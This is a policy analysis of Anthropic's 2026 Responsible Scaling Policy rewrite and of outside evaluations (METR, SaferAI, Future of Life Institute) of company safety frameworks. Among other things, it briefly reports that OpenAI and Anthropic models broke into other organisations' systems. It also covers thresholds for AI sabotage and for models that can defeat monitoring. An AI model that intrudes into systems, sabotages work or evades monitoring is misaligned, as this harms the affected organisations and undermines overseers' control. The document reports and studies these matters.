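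Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Trump will still be able to veto whatever the Democratic majorities pass. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect one. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations.

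## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and the reactions to it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced most of the earlier text. The company dropped its best-known promise, to pause if it could build dangerous models before it could put protections in place. Instead, it now sets public safety goals for itself and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It also lists stronger protections that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but it won't commit to them alone. Eleven other developers had published frameworks by then, many modelled on Anthropic's.

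### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. After the first year, it reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late and changed the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. In one field, the tests weren't designed to show whether a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

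In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to show that a model was well short of each threshold. That requirement later led Anthropic to put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The autonomy threshold, the most precise one in the 2023 policy, became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing but no longer required ASL-3.

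According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, version 2.0 also turned the exception for extreme emergencies into a clause about competitors. The clause, which still appears as a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

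Anthropic wrote its clause about rivals six months before OpenAI published a similar one. Anthropic's was looser in one respect, because it applied once a rival was on track to build a dangerous model, while OpenAI's applies only once the rival has released one. But Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to act.

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built a model at the level below. Two months later it released its first model under ASL-3 and had still not defined ASL-4.

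Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month of that release, and narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard had previously excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded attacks by any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, the group best placed to steal them.

Anthropic argued that its main worry was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. That may be true, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model at once, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic called the change minor, but it looks less so because the company was about to have to meet the standard for the first time.

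### What Anthropic thought had worked

Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite by going back over the four ways in which it had hoped the original policy would reduce risk.

| What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | Its verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model | Worked: it led to the classifiers against weapons misuse |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might then inform laws | Worked: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed, and governments began to require frameworks |
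| Crossing a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded companies and governments to act together | Mostly failed |
| By the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone, governments would be helping | Had not happened |

The first verdict is well supported, because Anthropic's researchers developed the classifiers to meet the policy's requirements. The second gives Anthropic somewhat too much credit, because Google DeepMind's approach came largely from earlier joint research, and Scott Wiener's first California bill became public before the policy did.

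Anthropic gave three reasons for the two failures. The first was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had been released before the results arrived. This evidence was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but not to persuade anyone else.

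Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the policy's threshold for research automation, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in Washington. The third was that no company alone could build the safeguards for the most dangerous models. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

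To support the third reason, Anthropic quoted a RAND report which found that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible". That is good evidence about level 5, but Anthropic's new industry recommendations mostly call for security close to level 4, and the quotation does not show that level 4 is out of reach.

### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists four thresholds. For each one, it describes what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors' actions, and what every developer should do to keep the risk low.

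| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help in making new and far more destructive ones | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
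| AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| AI that automates research or speeds it up dramatically | Pursue listed goals on security, logging, red-teaming and testing of the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

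The second row shows most clearly what Anthropic gave up. Under version 2.2, a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme was expected to need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic now promises only to apply its existing kind of protection more widely. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but that the new text does not make clear whether it would pause if it failed to meet even its own plan.

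Anthropic retained some promises to delay a model, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the research threshold, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them before proceeding. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a model.

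The new commitments apply weaker rules by default and tighten them only when Anthropic has clear evidence about its rivals, whereas the old competitor clause started from strict rules and allowed Anthropic to relax them. A company rarely has clear evidence about a competitor's unreleased models, so the weaker rules will apply in most cases.

Anthropic also changed its list of dangers, adding sabotage and removing nuclear and radiological weapons. It stopped mentioning cyberattacks, which version 2.2 had named as an ability under assessment without setting a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and suggested that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe. Leaving out cyberattacks looks like a poor choice, since the best-known failures of 2026 were models from OpenAI and Anthropic breaking into other organisations' systems. The July version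 still had no threshold for cyberattacks.

### The Roadmap and Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as targets rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it failed to reach them.

Anthropic has met several goals. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated red-teaming system in October, almost three months early. The system was meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties combined. Anthropic compared it with bounties held between April and September. The goal is demanding and fairly easy to state, but Anthropic ran the comparison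 itself.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover Anthropic's released models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk. They must go further than system cards, which mainly describe one model and its tests, by explaining how the company weighed the remaining danger against the benefits. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must say what it knows about those rivals and what it did to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

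Anthropic published its first risk report alongside version 3.0 of the policy and another in August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

Version 3.0 required an outside review of a report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had also redacted the public version too heavily for a researcher to judge its conclusions. Reviewers could not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic had to show them a nearly complete text, and they had to publish their criticisms. They had 30 days to comment, but Anthropic could act before they finished. Anthropic said it was already piloting such reviews and that no established organisations yet existed to do them.

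### Four updates in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers |
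| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose that it had redacted something; limited the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports to 200 employees |

Version 3.2 was the most useful, because a body with no financial stake in Anthropic can now demand a review before a model reaches the very high research threshold. Version 3.3 is harder to judge. To meet its weapons threshold, a model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. But the threshold now also covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, not only those that could do far more.

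The research threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory. Version 2.2 had quantified it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms multiplied that by 2.8 and improvements after training by another 3, for a combined gain of about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). Two years of progress in one would be about 1,200-fold (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

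Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years of progress in one year, and version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model also qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to about five times their cost. Anthropic does not count a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

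For example, suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year. A chip shortage would then cut growth to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be (3² = 9), yet the threshold is not crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the danger is runaway acceleration, which has not begun in this case. The drawback is that AI could be doing a large part of the research before the strictest rules apply.

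The threshold may already matter in practice. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy ahead of its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

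### A separate document for the law

Anthropic meets its legal duties through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important and to handle other legal requirements elsewhere.

A single document covering both the voluntary policy and California's SB 53 would be difficult to write, partly because the two define "catastrophic risk" differently. The policy uses the term for dangers such as human extinction or the breakdown of global systems, while SB 53 also covers far smaller disasters.

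Another likely reason, which Anthropic does not give, is that California can now fine a company for breaking its framework, under a law that took effect eight weeks before version 3.0. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach its red-teaming goal, and a company's lawyers would not want a promise like that in a document the state can enforce. Keeping such goals out of that document lets a company set more ambitious public goals than it could safely make legally binding.

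Anthropic must still halt work on a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, because it remains a signatory of the European Union's Code of Practice.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals develop the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He thinks a voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies, and he regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression that it promised one. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators practices to draw on, and spread knowledge about the risks.

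He thinks the policy did the first of these well when its goals were hard but achievable. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks required help from many departments with other priorities, and the written commitment gave staff a reason to cooperate. The goals for ASL-4 had the opposite effect. He saw no way to protect a model from the best-resourced states within about two years, short of a pause that might last years. Concluding that a model had crossed the threshold would have triggered that pause, so the policy pressured staff to conclude that it had not.

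Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good in the current political climate, and that it would make the company look alarmist while some rivals treated it as an opportunity. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but does not trust anyone to write them down in advance, because they depend on things like the political mood and how convincing the evidence is. He admits that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a *good* Roadmap or Risk Report, and that nobody knows yet whether the Roadmap will motivate staff as strongly as the threat of a delay did.

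His best point is about incentives. A company that must either stop or declare its model safe has a strong motive to declare it safe, and a report with no automatic penalty should be easier to write honestly. But removing the penalty also removes the company's main reason to act on the report.

### Was it a broken promise?

Many people who had followed the policy thought so. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to pause. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards as it learned, not to remove the link between them. Some also doubted that a company can persuade others to adopt protections it won't adopt itself.

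Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. In a 2024 essay, he had already suggested that companies include an exit clause in case a less careful rival was about to overtake them. Anthropic's policy had contained such a clause since October 2024.

The written record mostly supports the critics. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests that it intended to pause if necessary. Version 2.2 still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the competitor clause in a footnote. Anthropic removed that commitment without claiming that a rival had triggered the clause, and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful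 developers pause while others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen".

The board had the power to change the policy, and Anthropic announced and explained the change openly. This was more honest than quietly ignoring the old text, but people who had relied on the promise still lost it. One early defender of the policies accepted that they had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, and now thought this very unlikely.

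### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have hurt Anthropic, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will cause less alarm. They were less worried than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause.

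They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it formally while using the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, which was to admit the problem and offer more openness in return. They especially valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

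They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They also argued that if the real obstacle is that companies won't act together, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more, with a legislative framework in June and a draft bill in October. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

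Williams and Freund were also concerned that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open. Other developers' changes do not settle whether this concern was justified. Some of the most important loosening came before the rewrite. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its explicit provision for a hold in September 2025. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite cannot have influenced either change, though its 2024 competitor clause may have influenced both.

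Other companies have since both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In April, Google DeepMind raised the security it recommends for models that could help with weapons, but dropped the threshold for models that can defeat monitoring. In June, xAI removed its numerical limits on deployment while adapting its framework to European rules. The Future of Life Institute counted Meta among four companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, it proposed written safety documentation for frontier training runs, which, like a Risk Report, would cover models before their release. Where companies gave reasons for their changes, they cited the law or their own incidents, not Anthropic's rewrite.

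## How alike the frameworks are and how well companies keep them

The companies' frameworks are more alike in their headings than in their substance. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve existing frameworks for nine elements. All twelve described limits on the use of a dangerous model, but only eight set out conditions for halting development.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
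|---|---|---|
| Deployment limits | 12 | – |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | – |
| Weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

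Six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had four. Naver and NVIDIA each described conditions for stopping but had no capability thresholds, so something other than a model's measured ability would have to trigger the stop.

A count like this shows that companies address the same subjects, but not how firm their promises are. METR counted Google DeepMind's framework in both halting rows, although version 3.0 no longer mentioned a hold and only implied one through its criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's framework is in the same two rows, but it requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The count also went out of date quickly, because Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause two months later.

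### Four thresholds for biological weapons

The nine frameworks with capability thresholds differ in what would trigger those thresholds. The table compares four companies' thresholds for helping non-experts, using the versions METR quotes. Anthropic and Meta have since revised their frameworks.

| Company | Who gets the help | What they become able to do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
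| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | "Significantly help" |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Carry out the company's reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
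| Meta (critical) | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological laboratory work | The model must "uniquely enable" the scenario |

Suppose a model gives a biology student real help in making a known biological agent but none in spreading it. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the student can create the threat, so the model would probably count as High. Anthropic's threshold also required the ability to deploy the weapon, so the model might have stayed below it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the help would add on average, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Meta could decide that the model was below its critical threshold because the student could get the same help elsewhere.

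Level names are also inconsistent across frameworks. A model that makes it much easier for an unskilled person to produce a known weapon is Critical under Microsoft's framework but only High under OpenAI's.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected early complaints that the frameworks were too vague and too different from one another for outsiders to verify. Pistillo wanted standards bodies to break each dangerous ability down into the smaller skills a model needs first. All companies would then test for the same skills, so outsiders could compare their results directly.

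### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how much each company promised under the shared headings. Lily Stelling, who had earlier compared company documents with the draft European Code, wrote it with colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria.

The criteria come from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governing the whole process. Each score runs from 0% for a subject the company did not mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. "We may" scores lower than "we will". On outside audits, for example:

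- G42 got 90% for promising yearly external audits of its compliance.
- Anthropic got 75% because its roughly yearly reviews would cover only procedure, not whether the safeguards worked.
- OpenAI got 50% for requiring outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its compliance with the framework.
- Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 10% for saying that they might involve outside experts.

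The overall scores were low.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risk | Setting acceptable risk | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
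| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row combines the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the top-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Amazon had the most detailed security measures, Naver had one of the clearest testing schedules, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills.

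The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined score is 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. On acceptable risk, even the combined score is only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet worked out how to do this well. No company stated the probability of catastrophe above which it would consider the risk too high, the figure Simeon Campos had asked for in 2023. Campos co-wrote the study and was lead author of the 2025 paper its criteria come from, so the study partly measured the companies against the views of one of their early critics.

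Other results were worse still:

- Every company scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.
- None scored above 10% on setting a measurable limit for how often safeguards against misuse may fail. That would be a harsh verdict on xAI's December 2025 text, which allowed answers to fewer than one in 20 restricted questions.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

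The researchers also scored companies on whether they firmly commit to halting development when safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50%, and Google DeepMind was among the eight at 25% or below. xAI was among the four at 50%, even though METR had found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and careful readers can disagree about whether such hedged wording counts as a condition.

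Anthropic's 34% is its score against a benchmark that the researchers call aspirational, not the share of its risks that it manages. They checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set far too high. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

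### The Future of Life Institute's grades

SaferAI read only the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used a much wider range of evidence for its July 2026 index, including model cards, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

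| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety means readiness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework but scored only a little below xAI, which had one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments.

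The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share that aim. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the dangers of AI, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that is trying to build superintelligence can hardly endorse that, so the indicator measures agreement with a policy as well as how careful the company is. These views probably make the grades harsher for every company, but they do less to explain why Anthropic scores higher than xAI.

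SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the two rankings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its frameworks grade. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, and they assessed a newer version of Anthropic's policy than SaferAI had. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for frameworks.

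Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The index's reviewers found weaker promises to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which supports the claim of erosion. The claim about governments is more debatable, because by July California's law was in force and the European Commission was weeks from being able to issue fines, though neither government sets the thresholds companies must use.

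### Did companies keep their White House promises?

The most systematic study of whether companies kept their word covers the 2023 White House commitments rather than the frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applies them to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

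OpenAI met 25 of the 30 tests (83%), Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Apple met four, and the companies averaged 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and none met all three tests, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits their other results, because the five companies that scored got at most two points each, which makes a maximum of 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

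A company that published no evidence may still have kept its promise, however. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each found something they could safely disclose about their security.

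High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. The eight that made either averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also could not tell which steps companies would have taken anyway.

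### Who has checked compliance with a framework

None of these studies compared a framework with a company's internal records. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and reported four lapses. Anthropic and G42 promised outside reviews, which would be a stronger check on whether they follow their rules.

The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of a model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

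xAI provides the clearest example of a company failing to do what it had written. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the company gave outsiders no explanation to judge.

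### Weak promises or unpublished practice?

The low scores support the criticism that the companies have promised little that anyone could hold them to. If a company writes that it "may" pause when a risk is not "acceptable", it can continue or stop without breaking its word. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that the current texts are better at helping companies develop their own methods than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

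One objection to these grades is that they reward companies for writing things down. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A careful company would score badly in SaferAI's study if it published little, and well-written documents could earn a careless company a good score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly says that the Future of Life Institute's broader grades do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

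xAI's results show that the reply has force. SaferAI gave the company 75% for its commitment to disclose risks publicly, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, in a study that also records the missing model card. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap at Meta, whose whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks even though the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising it.

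But this mostly makes the high scores less reliable. If a framework has no firm condition for stopping, better conduct in private doesn't add one, and the public still can't predict what the company will do. The scores are therefore good evidence that the promises are weak, but they don't reliably show which company is safest. Smaller developers can also make promises more easily, because their models may never reach the thresholds.

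Companies' unpublished safety practices may not be stronger than their published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented safeguards matched real-world results. A company that has not checked cannot know that its safeguards work better than its framework suggests.

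SaferAI lowers companies' ratings for vague wording, but California's law gives companies a reason to use it, because precise promises are easier to enforce.
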